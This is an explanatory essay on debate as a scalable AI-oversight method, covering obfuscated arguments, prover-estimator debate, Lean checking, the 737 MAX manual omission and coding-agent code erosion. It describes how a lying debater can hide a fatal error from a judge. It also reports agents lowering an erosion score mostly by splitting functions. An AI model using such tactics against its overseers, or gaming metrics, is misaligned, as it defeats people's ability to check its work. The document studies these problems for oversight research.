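A proof thousands of pages long can fail because of a single step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over such a proof, in which Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they narrow their disagreement to one inference that the judge can check. By saying "first", Alice has accepted everything before page 1729, so she can't reject earlier statements one after another.

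The witness consists of the bad step and the few earlier statements it relies on, perhaps three places in thousands of pages. The critic also has to show that the step matters. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on advanced proofs, distinguishes a fatal error, which stops the proof from establishing its conclusion, from a recoverable one, which a minor correction would fix. Even if Alice is right about Lemma 23.8, Bob might be able to repair it in a paragraph.

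All this assumes that Alice knows where the mistake is. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that one wrong assertion can leave the rest of a proof locally valid, with no visible sign of the error. When Alice and Bob argued about the number of primes up to 1,000, Bob knew the true counts, so he could always tell which half of the range to dispute. In some arguments, neither debater can tell which part to dispute, even though both know that the conclusion is false.

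### How human debaters ran into the problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on further debates between people about physics puzzles. Cross-examination and other rules had dealt with the simpler tricks, such as switching between two meanings of a word. But a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, in which the fatal error was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

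The arguments are trees in which the answer depends on a few subclaims, each of which depends on further subclaims. At the early branches, the honest debater couldn't tell which part of the tree contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to check every claim.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a strategy for the liar. The liar picks a subclaim that would support the liar's answer if the judge accepted it. The subclaim must be probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then defends that subclaim by picking another in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

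### Four claims, one of them false

Their example from formal logic shows how this works. Suppose a liar has to defend a statement F that both debaters know is false. The liar picks a statement A that nobody present can settle and that has an even chance of being true, perhaps that some enormous number has an even number of prime factors. The liar then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

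Together these imply F, so at least one must be false. If A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false but claim 2 is true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false.

To defend the two claims, the liar picks two more such statements, B and C, and replaces each claim with a pair:

| Claim | What it says | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
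| 1.2 | If claim 1.1 is true, then A | A and B are both false |
| 2.1 | If C, then claim 2 | A and C are both true |
| 2.2 | If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The liar can keep splitting claims like this. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the critic knows that one is false but has only a one-in-1,024 chance of picking it.

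It doesn't help the critic to ask the defender which half of the argument is weaker. A truthful defender would answer that both halves are equally likely to contain the error, because nobody knows more than that. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the defender has stated every claim openly and all its copies give the same answers. Having to commit to its answers makes a liar reveal what it knows about the details of its story, but this defender knows no more about them than the critic does.

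### Why failing to find the error proves so little

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument contains an error. If a critic with a one-in-1,024 chance of finding such an error finds none, the judge should lower that estimate to 49.98%.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. In a slightly tidied version of their example, a liar says that it is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims is false, but a critic who could always tell which half of a range contained the factor would find a secret prime after about a thousand halvings. The security of RSA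 encryption depends on people being unable to do that.

The honest debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that it makes the fast test reliable. The liar can give the same reply as the critic, that one of these steps must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. If the judge then checks a few steps of each argument, the steps checked in the honest argument will all be correct, and so, almost certainly, will those checked in the liar's.

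Barnes and Christiano don't think this liar would succeed. The honest debater could probably explain to the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be fairly easy to find, while a prime factor would not. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then count as evidence. They found it harder to draw this distinction in physics, where the honest arguments were long and fragile too. They drew up two trees of honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater. An expert may also distrust an argument because of long experience with similar problems, and that experience is hard to pass on in a debate.

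This sharply reduces what debate can do in theory. Debate with unlimited debaters reaches PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a witness that a fast checker using random numbers can verify with high probability. MA is not much more than NP, which a single helper with an exhibit could already handle.

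### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to ban claims that nobody can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a protocol with three steps, in which Alice is now the defender and Bob the critic:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
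3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. Bob can find the error because he can work through the steps in order and stop at the first bad one. A liar trying to show that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

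People disagree about some steps, so in another version Alice states how likely a person is to agree with each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study because of a flaw in its method and says there is a three-quarters chance a person would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her figure.

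The size of the sample doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. The published protocol requires 192d² log 100 judgements, where d is 150K and K measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final answer. With K = 1, this is about 20 million judgements. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements.

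A more serious limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI may reach an answer quickly with shortcuts learned in training, while a version that people can check might be as long as all its training data. If Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify, writing out everything takes a million steps, while expanding only one disputed step takes 2,000 in all. But Bob then has to choose which step to expand, and Alice can bring back the obfuscated argument by filling her 1,000 steps with claims that neither of them can judge.

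The same post explores a way for Bob to expose such bluffing. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, he reveals the factor. This works only if the copy can't tell a planted problem from a real one. For some problems Bob can't plant an answer, because producing any solved example is too hard. A reader also pointed out that Alice could say "I don't know".

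### Putting odds on the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the critic can win without finding the error. Bob only has to put sensible odds on each claim, and it is Alice who has to find a mistake in his odds. The current version, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, runs as follows:

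1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
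5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule determines what this implies for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 on it for higher stakes.
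7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the logic example, Bob first says that F is certainly false. If Alice presents all four claims at once, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with what he said about F, so Alice gains nothing in step 5. She then picks a claim, which Bob considers 75% likely to be true, and has to say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she says "too low" and a person could then judge the claim, she would gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 one time in four, so her average gain would be zero.

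An honest Alice does better because she knows which subclaims are true and can pick the one on which Bob's odds are furthest from the truth. Bob may keep giving false odds for several rounds. But eventually either his odds or the human verdict will be correct, and by then the stakes are high enough for Alice to win back more than she has lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for each side. Let d be the number of levels in the argument and ρ a measure of its fragility. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, any Alice earns on average at most

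(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Bob's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

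The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to build one. It uses a procedure that starts with equal odds on everything and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob doesn't need to be much more powerful than Alice. But nobody can carry out the procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. Training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

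### Why a proof is too fragile

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if random errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies say a drug works, then "most studies say it works" has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof that needs every step is far less stable, and Li and colleagues show that its ρ equals the number of steps.

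A dishonest Bob can exploit this by claiming that a correct proof of 1,000 steps has exactly one wrong step, and that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. He has rejected the entire proof, but his probability for any one step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so an honest Alice gains almost nothing by pointing to a single step.

Dividing the proof into halves doesn't help. Each division has ρ = 2, but a proof of 1,024 steps needs ten divisions, so d = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d, which here is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the same as the number of steps.

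Li and colleagues prove that, under any rules that let the critic and the judge ask for human judgements only one at a time, the number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d. For a proof of 1,024 steps that each need a separate judgement, their theorem implies that the critic and the judge together need at least 820 judgements to be right 90% of the time, so somebody has to read most of the proof. A mathematician who can sense which half of a proof looks wrong might do better, since the theorem doesn't cover that kind of insight.

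When an argument is unstable, prover-estimator debate still protects the judge from a false conclusion, but it does so by rejecting unstable arguments, including sound ones.

### Does this solve the problem?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break arguments into parts. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why. Pfau thought most people who knew of the problem should find it significant that the critic can now beat a liar. Barnes answered that the original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

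Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. Irving thought most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that the field needs more datasets designed to probe it and more debates between people. Brown-Cohen and Irving also point out that a stable argument exists whenever a conclusion has enough independent evidence behind it, though nobody knows how often this happens.

Barnes acknowledged that the problem may be rare. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, and the method for constructing obfuscated arguments may not work for every false claim. But Barnes's objection seems right for long proofs. The protocol stops a liar from winning with an obfuscated proof, but it also stops an honest debater whose only argument is a long proof.

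### Errors that experts have marked

How often a critic gets stuck also depends on how well models find errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long answers in which experts marked the errors or confirmed that there were none. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025.

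Recchia and colleagues wanted to know where the errors were because most earlier studies of debate had recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Such a study counts a judge who rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason as correct, but that judge may be wrong about the next proof. Newer tests are stricter. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores a system on telling sound proofs from flawed ones and on naming the first wrong step in each flawed proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires the right reason. Its test has 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, 13 of them flawed, in which expert referees identified 24 errors.

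Experts miss errors too, and models can evidently help find them. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems published by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). After people also reviewed the problems, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 and removed 12, or 42% in total.

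We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from these results. Someone has to know where an error is to mark it, so a dataset of marked errors leaves out errors that nobody can find.

### Letting a machine check every step

In mathematics, nobody has to search for the wrong step if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that both people and AI systems can use. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it catches even one bad step among a million. A liar who claims "if B, then A" therefore has to prove it, even if the critic can't refute it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

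The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs came with versions for Lean. The theorem concerns the *permanent*, which is calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that none exists for the permanent of a table of ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

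Once a Lean version passes the checker, nobody has to search either proof for a bad step. A critic can still question whether the Lean statement means VP ≠ VNP. Suppose its definition of a calculation allowed addition, multiplication and positive constants but not negative ones. Every step of the proof could be correct, but the theorem would be much weaker, because mathematicians showed decades ago that the permanent is hard to calculate without subtraction. To show the flaw, the critic would only have to quote the definition and point out that no such calculation can produce x − y.

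The judge in such a dispute has to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. Some definitions depend on others, so the judge may have to read several pages. That is still far less than a long proof, and the critic can point to the line that matters.

Choosing the right definition can be difficult even for specialists. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. The faulty definition used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers to other subclaims, whereas the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who didn't write the preprint, found the error and helped fix it. A complete Lean version would presumably have revealed that the proof didn't work, but not which definition to use instead.

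## A manual that leaves something out: the Boeing 737 MAX

A critic who notices a missing explanation has nothing to quote, whereas a wrong step in a proof is on some page even when nobody can find it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Soerjanto Tjahjono, the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee, said that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training included information about MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

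### What the pilots could read

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian committee's official account, explains that MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A pilot could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could act again five seconds later.

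In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the Flight Crew Operations Manual. Its reasons were that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would deal with a failure. KNKT found that the discussions never covered the kind of failure that occurred on flight 610.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, made the request in an email of 30 March to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." A few hours earlier, Boeing had approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.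 The committee's staff could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign. The FAA agreed to the deletion.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days after the crash. It described how the stabiliser could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches, but it didn't mention MCAS. The FAA issued a directive the next day, after deleting the name MCAS from a draft. On 10 November, Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS. Four months later, MCAS acted on another faulty sensor reading and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people.

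The FAA's account contradicts the common story that the name MCAS survived in the manual's list of abbreviations. When the committee's chairman asked why the directive had left out the name, the FAA replied that it "did not exist in the aircraft documentation available to pilots" and might have confused them in an emergency. The FAA's reply is a claim about every page of those documents, so one copy of the manual containing the entry would refute it.

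### The defender has to find a page

Proving the claim "the manual contains no explanation of MCAS" requires checking every page, but a single page can refute it. Like "no scene is slow", the claim is therefore on the coNP side, and the defender is the one who can present a short witness. A critic who alleges a contradiction or a failing input has to show it, whereas if the critic alleges an omission, the defender has to cite a page containing the missing material or lose.

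If the story about the abbreviations is true, the defender can cite the line that spells out "MCAS", and the judge can read it in a few seconds. The debate is then about whether that line counts as an explanation. The critic should win easily, because a pilot who read it would not learn that MCAS moves the stabiliser, when it does so, or how to stop it.

Other pages would be harder to judge, and a critic could reject each one for lacking some further detail. The critic should therefore have to say at the start what an adequate explanation would contain. This commitment is like the defender's schedule in the building plan, except that it keeps the critic from changing the standard.

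Boeing's bulletin describes what MCAS does without naming it, while the abbreviation list names it without describing it. A computer search for "MCAS" would therefore find the list and miss the bulletin. The search could show within a second that a document lacks the word, but not that it lacks an explanation. The defender may also need more than one page to show that the explanation is there, for instance if one chapter describes the movement of the stabiliser and another describes the sensor.

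The debaters also have to agree on which documents count. In July 2014, Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS. Those slides would refute the claim that Boeing never told any airline about MCAS, but not a claim about what the manual leaves out. They also predate the redesign of MCAS, so a pilot who had seen them would still have had outdated information.

If the explanation is missing, the critic can lose only if the judge accepts an irrelevant page. A critic who wrongly says it is missing wins only if the defender fails to find it or the judge fails to recognise it. The defender should be able to find it, because one reading of the manual is enough, and the manual's author would probably already know where to look.

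### Did pilots need the explanation?

A flight manual leaves out most facts about an aircraft, such as how its seats are made, so the critic also has to show that pilots needed to know about MCAS. That requires a separate argument with different evidence.

A defender could cite US regulations to argue that the manual has no flaw, even while admitting that it doesn't explain MCAS. The regulations bar a flight manual from including information "not directly related to airworthiness or not under the control of the crew", and KNKT reports that this was part of the case for leaving MCAS out.

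Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation of MCAS as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault for which they already had a checklist. The critic could reply by comparing the symptoms. A runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused when the pilots used their trim switches. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts an electric nose-down movement, but this didn't work while MCAS was active. Two short technical descriptions would be enough to show the judge these differences.

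The defender might then point to the aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. They used the runaway stabiliser checklist without having heard of MCAS. But it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. The captain attributed the fault to the closest system he knew about, the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. He wrote in his report that it was "running to the wrong direction". The flight shows that pilots could recover without an explanation, but it supports the critic more, because so long a delay could easily have been fatal.

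A critic with access to Boeing's files could have made much of this argument before either crash. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots respond quickly enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the ten-second result in six internal Boeing documents written between 2015 and 2018, but found no sign that Boeing had given any of them to the FAA.

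It is less certain that an explanation would have prevented the crashes. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened after Boeing had described MCAS to airlines. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the FAA's directive was insufficient because it neither explained how MCAS used the sensor nor required training. KNKT concludes only that knowing about MCAS would have improved the pilots' chances. A critic needs to prove only that much to show that the omission was a flaw, but the judge has to weigh the evidence, not just check whether a page exists.

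### "Never" in a program and in a novel

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction when they verify programs meant to run indefinitely. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift's doors opening between floors. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the lift answering every call.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a formal definition of liveness in 1985. Let P be the set of infinite runs that satisfy a property, let σ be a run, and let σᵢ be its first i states. The two kinds are then:

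- **Safety:** if σ is not in P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by β is not in P, for every continuation β.
- **Liveness:** for every finite stretch α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

The first definition means that every violation can be proved by a finite recording. A recording that ends with the lift's doors open between floors proves the fault, whatever the lift does next. Under the second definition, no finite recording can prove that a liveness property has been violated. If somebody has waited an hour for the lift, it might still come in the next minute.

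Engineers can make the second kind of fault provable by adding a deadline. "The lift answers every call within five minutes" is a safety property, and a recording of a call going unanswered for five minutes refutes it. A critic who knows how the lift's program works can instead show that it passes through a series of states without answering the call and returns to exactly the state it started from. The program can repeat that series forever, so a record of one pass is enough to prove the fault.

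An unresolved subplot in a novel resembles an unanswered call. Suppose a character's sister disappears in chapter 3 of a novel published in instalments. While more chapters are still to come, no chapter can prove that the author has forgotten her, because the next one might bring her back. Once the novel is finished, a judge can check whether she returns, but if there are 40 chapters, the judge has to read the 37 that follow her disappearance.

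In a debate, the critic quotes the disappearance and the defender has to quote the resolution. If the defender cites a line in chapter 31 about a grave with the sister's initials on it, the judge reads the two passages and decides whether the grave resolves the disappearance. The critic again has to show that the missing part was needed, since novelists sometimes leave a mystery open on purpose. Unlike the manual's critic, the novel's critic can find some of the evidence in the book itself, because a disappearance that takes up a whole chapter creates a stronger expectation of an answer than one mentioned in passing.

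The same problem is hidden in every contradiction between two passages, because the critic also claims that no third passage reconciles them.

### Noticing what isn't there

Somebody has to notice an omission before a critic can allege it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this in a very simple case. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The test had 4,302 tasks, and the two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words.

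They scored the answers by F1, which is low if a model misses deleted lines or lists lines that are still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. Both used extra reasoning. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Pull requests were the hardest, and no model scored above 40.0% on them.

Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. The same models had scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% on the poems with deletions.

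The researchers suspect that this is due to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each word. An inserted line gives attention something to pick out, but a deleted line leaves nothing behind. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something:

| Model | Average, gaps unmarked | Average, gaps marked | Pull requests, gaps unmarked | Pull requests, gaps marked |
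|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 29.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 46.8% |

The markers clearly helped, but they also showed the models where to look, which would help any reader. The result fits the explanation about attention but doesn't prove it. The models still made many mistakes with the markers, so part of the difficulty must be working out which lines belong in the gaps.

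In a further test, the researchers varied the share of deleted lines from zero to a half, and models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This suggests that a critic may struggle to find one missing explanation in a long manual.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do with ordinary software. A simple program can compare two versions of a document and list every deletion, so a model that can run code could get a perfect score. A harder problem is that a critic usually has no complete version to compare with. The 737 MAX was an exception, because Boeing had asked to delete references to MCAS. Comparing the drafts from before and after would have shown exactly what was deleted.

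### Giving the gap a location

Even without an earlier draft, a critic can show an omission if the manual has a suitable structure. Suppose it has an alphabetical index that must list every automatic function, and "Mach trim" is followed immediately by "Master caution". "Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System" would come between them, so these two neighbouring entries prove that the index leaves it out. The judge doesn't have to read the rest of the index, provided it really is in alphabetical order.

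This proves only that the index has a gap, because the manual might explain MCAS on a page that the index doesn't mention. But if the rules of the debate let the defender cite only pages that the index mentions, that page doesn't count. This is a reasonable rule for an emergency manual, since a pilot who can't find an explanation is hardly better off than one who doesn't have it.

A stricter rule would make the defender fill in a table listing each function that can move part of the aircraft without a pilot's command, along with the manual page that explains it. An omission would then appear as an empty cell that can be pointed out to the judge. If the defender enters the page with the list of abbreviations, the judge can read that page and reject the entry.

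The defender might leave MCAS out of the table. The critic would then need a document outside the manual showing that MCAS exists and moves the stabiliser. Any of Boeing's internal descriptions of MCAS would do, but a critic who had only the manual would have no reason to suspect that a row was missing.

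## A codebase whose complexity is concentrated in a few functions

Some flaws depend on a total across every part of an artifact. For example, a program may be hard to maintain because a few enormous functions contain most of its complicated logic. A short excerpt can't prove this, because the share of the logic in those functions also depends on how much is in all the others. This flaw can be defined exactly, so it is a clean test of what debate can do with flaws that depend on a total.

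### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, released in March 2026 and revised in May) studies what happens to programs when AI coding agents keep adding to them. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but doesn't remember writing it.

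One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only for exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the grammatical structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organise the code. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite a lot of it.

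None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. In 77% of the runs, the code became more *eroded*, meaning that a larger share of its complexity was in overly complex functions. The average number of such functions per program rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last.

In a problem called forge, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one short helper function could have replaced.

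For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to frameworks with two million lines of code. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Popular and obscure projects had similar averages. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so people's code decays too, but less consistently than the agents' code does. Some of the gap may come from the kind of software, since the agents were writing small programs from scratch, while many of the projects were large and long established.

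### How to calculate erosion

The calculation starts with the *cyclomatic complexity* of each function, CC for short. This is the number of points at which the code can take one of two paths, plus one. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with the function's length in source lines (SLOC) to get its *mass*:

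mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Doubling a function's complexity doubles its mass, but its length has to quadruple to have the same effect. The square root is there so that complexity counts for more than length. Erosion is then a fraction:

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

The measure is 0 if no function has a complexity above 10, and 1 if every function does. The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon, a popular tool for analysing Python code.

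The main function in forge grew from a complexity of 13 and a mass of about 80 to a complexity of 92 and a mass of about 1,425, if all its lines count as source lines.

### Newer models, and an easy way to lower the score

In October 2026, the newest model on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, was still GPT 5.5. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four later models, none of them its developer's strongest, on 35 of the benchmark's problems. When the models got no special instructions, erosion at the last checkpoint was about 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.71 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.63 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.43 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the study left out test code and looked only at the final program. Still, newer models evidently don't avoid the problem by default.

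Coding agents can avoid concentrating complexity in a few functions if they are told to. When the agents received a general reminder about readable code after every change, Haiku's erosion fell to 0.05, but Luna's fell only to 0.70. Chapados and colleagues then added a report that listed each changed function with a complexity above 6. With these reports, all four models kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The reports had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed.

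Much of this improvement came from splitting large functions. A function with 18 branches has a complexity of 19. If an agent splits it into two functions with nine branches each, both have a complexity of 10 and erosion drops to zero, although the program still branches at all the same points. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion, counting every function called from only one place as part of its caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained.

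The improvement can still be real, since the same three models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total. The researchers examined 20 of the largest reductions and judged that in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named pieces that a programmer could test separately. But a low score doesn't show that a program is well divided, which is much harder to establish.

### Why one ugly function proves little

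A critic could show the judge the main function in forge, with its 240 lines and seven pairs of copied branches. This would prove the program contains an ugly function, but erosion is a share of the program's total mass, so it also depends on code the judge hasn't seen. Suppose every other function has nine lines and a complexity of 4, and therefore a mass of 12. The main function alone would make erosion 0.75 if there were 40 of these small functions, but only 0.10 if there were 1,070.

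Even quoting every complex function may not show that most of a program's complexity is in them. Suppose a program has 1,024 functions, of which 124 have a complexity above 10 and a combined mass of 13,600. The other 900 have a combined mass of 6,400, so erosion is 0.68, the average for the agents in SlopCodeBench. The critic shows the judge all 124 complex functions and truthfully adds that each of the others is ten lines long and has a complexity of at most 10. The judge still can't tell whether erosion is above one half, because it would be 0.83 if the others all had a complexity of 1 and 0.32 if they all had a complexity of 10. To prove that it is, the critic also has to show much of the simple code, which has nothing wrong with it.

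Even the exact erosion figure doesn't tell a maintainer whether business rules are gathered in one class or kept in separate functions. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had an AI agent add the same 60 business rules to two versions of a web application, one built with the Spring framework and the other with OfficeFloor. The agent normally added each rule to a central class in the Spring version, while each rule became a separate function in the OfficeFloor version. Average erosion was slightly higher in the OfficeFloor version (0.13 compared with 0.09), though the difference could be due to chance.

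Some of the rules, such as checking a card number or standardising a phone number, need many branches wherever the agent puts them. In the Spring version, 62% of the mass above the cutoff was in the one class that every new rule had to change, compared with none in the OfficeFloor version. When Sagenschneider applied the erosion formula to that class alone, the Spring version scored 0.20 and the OfficeFloor version 0. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and so has an interest in this result, but the arithmetic supports the general point that a complicated function does less harm if nobody ever needs to open it than if everybody has to edit it.

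In Orlanski and colleagues' own data, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). So a critic who proves that a program is heavily eroded would still need a separate argument that the erosion will do harm.

### Requirements that no number of runs can refute

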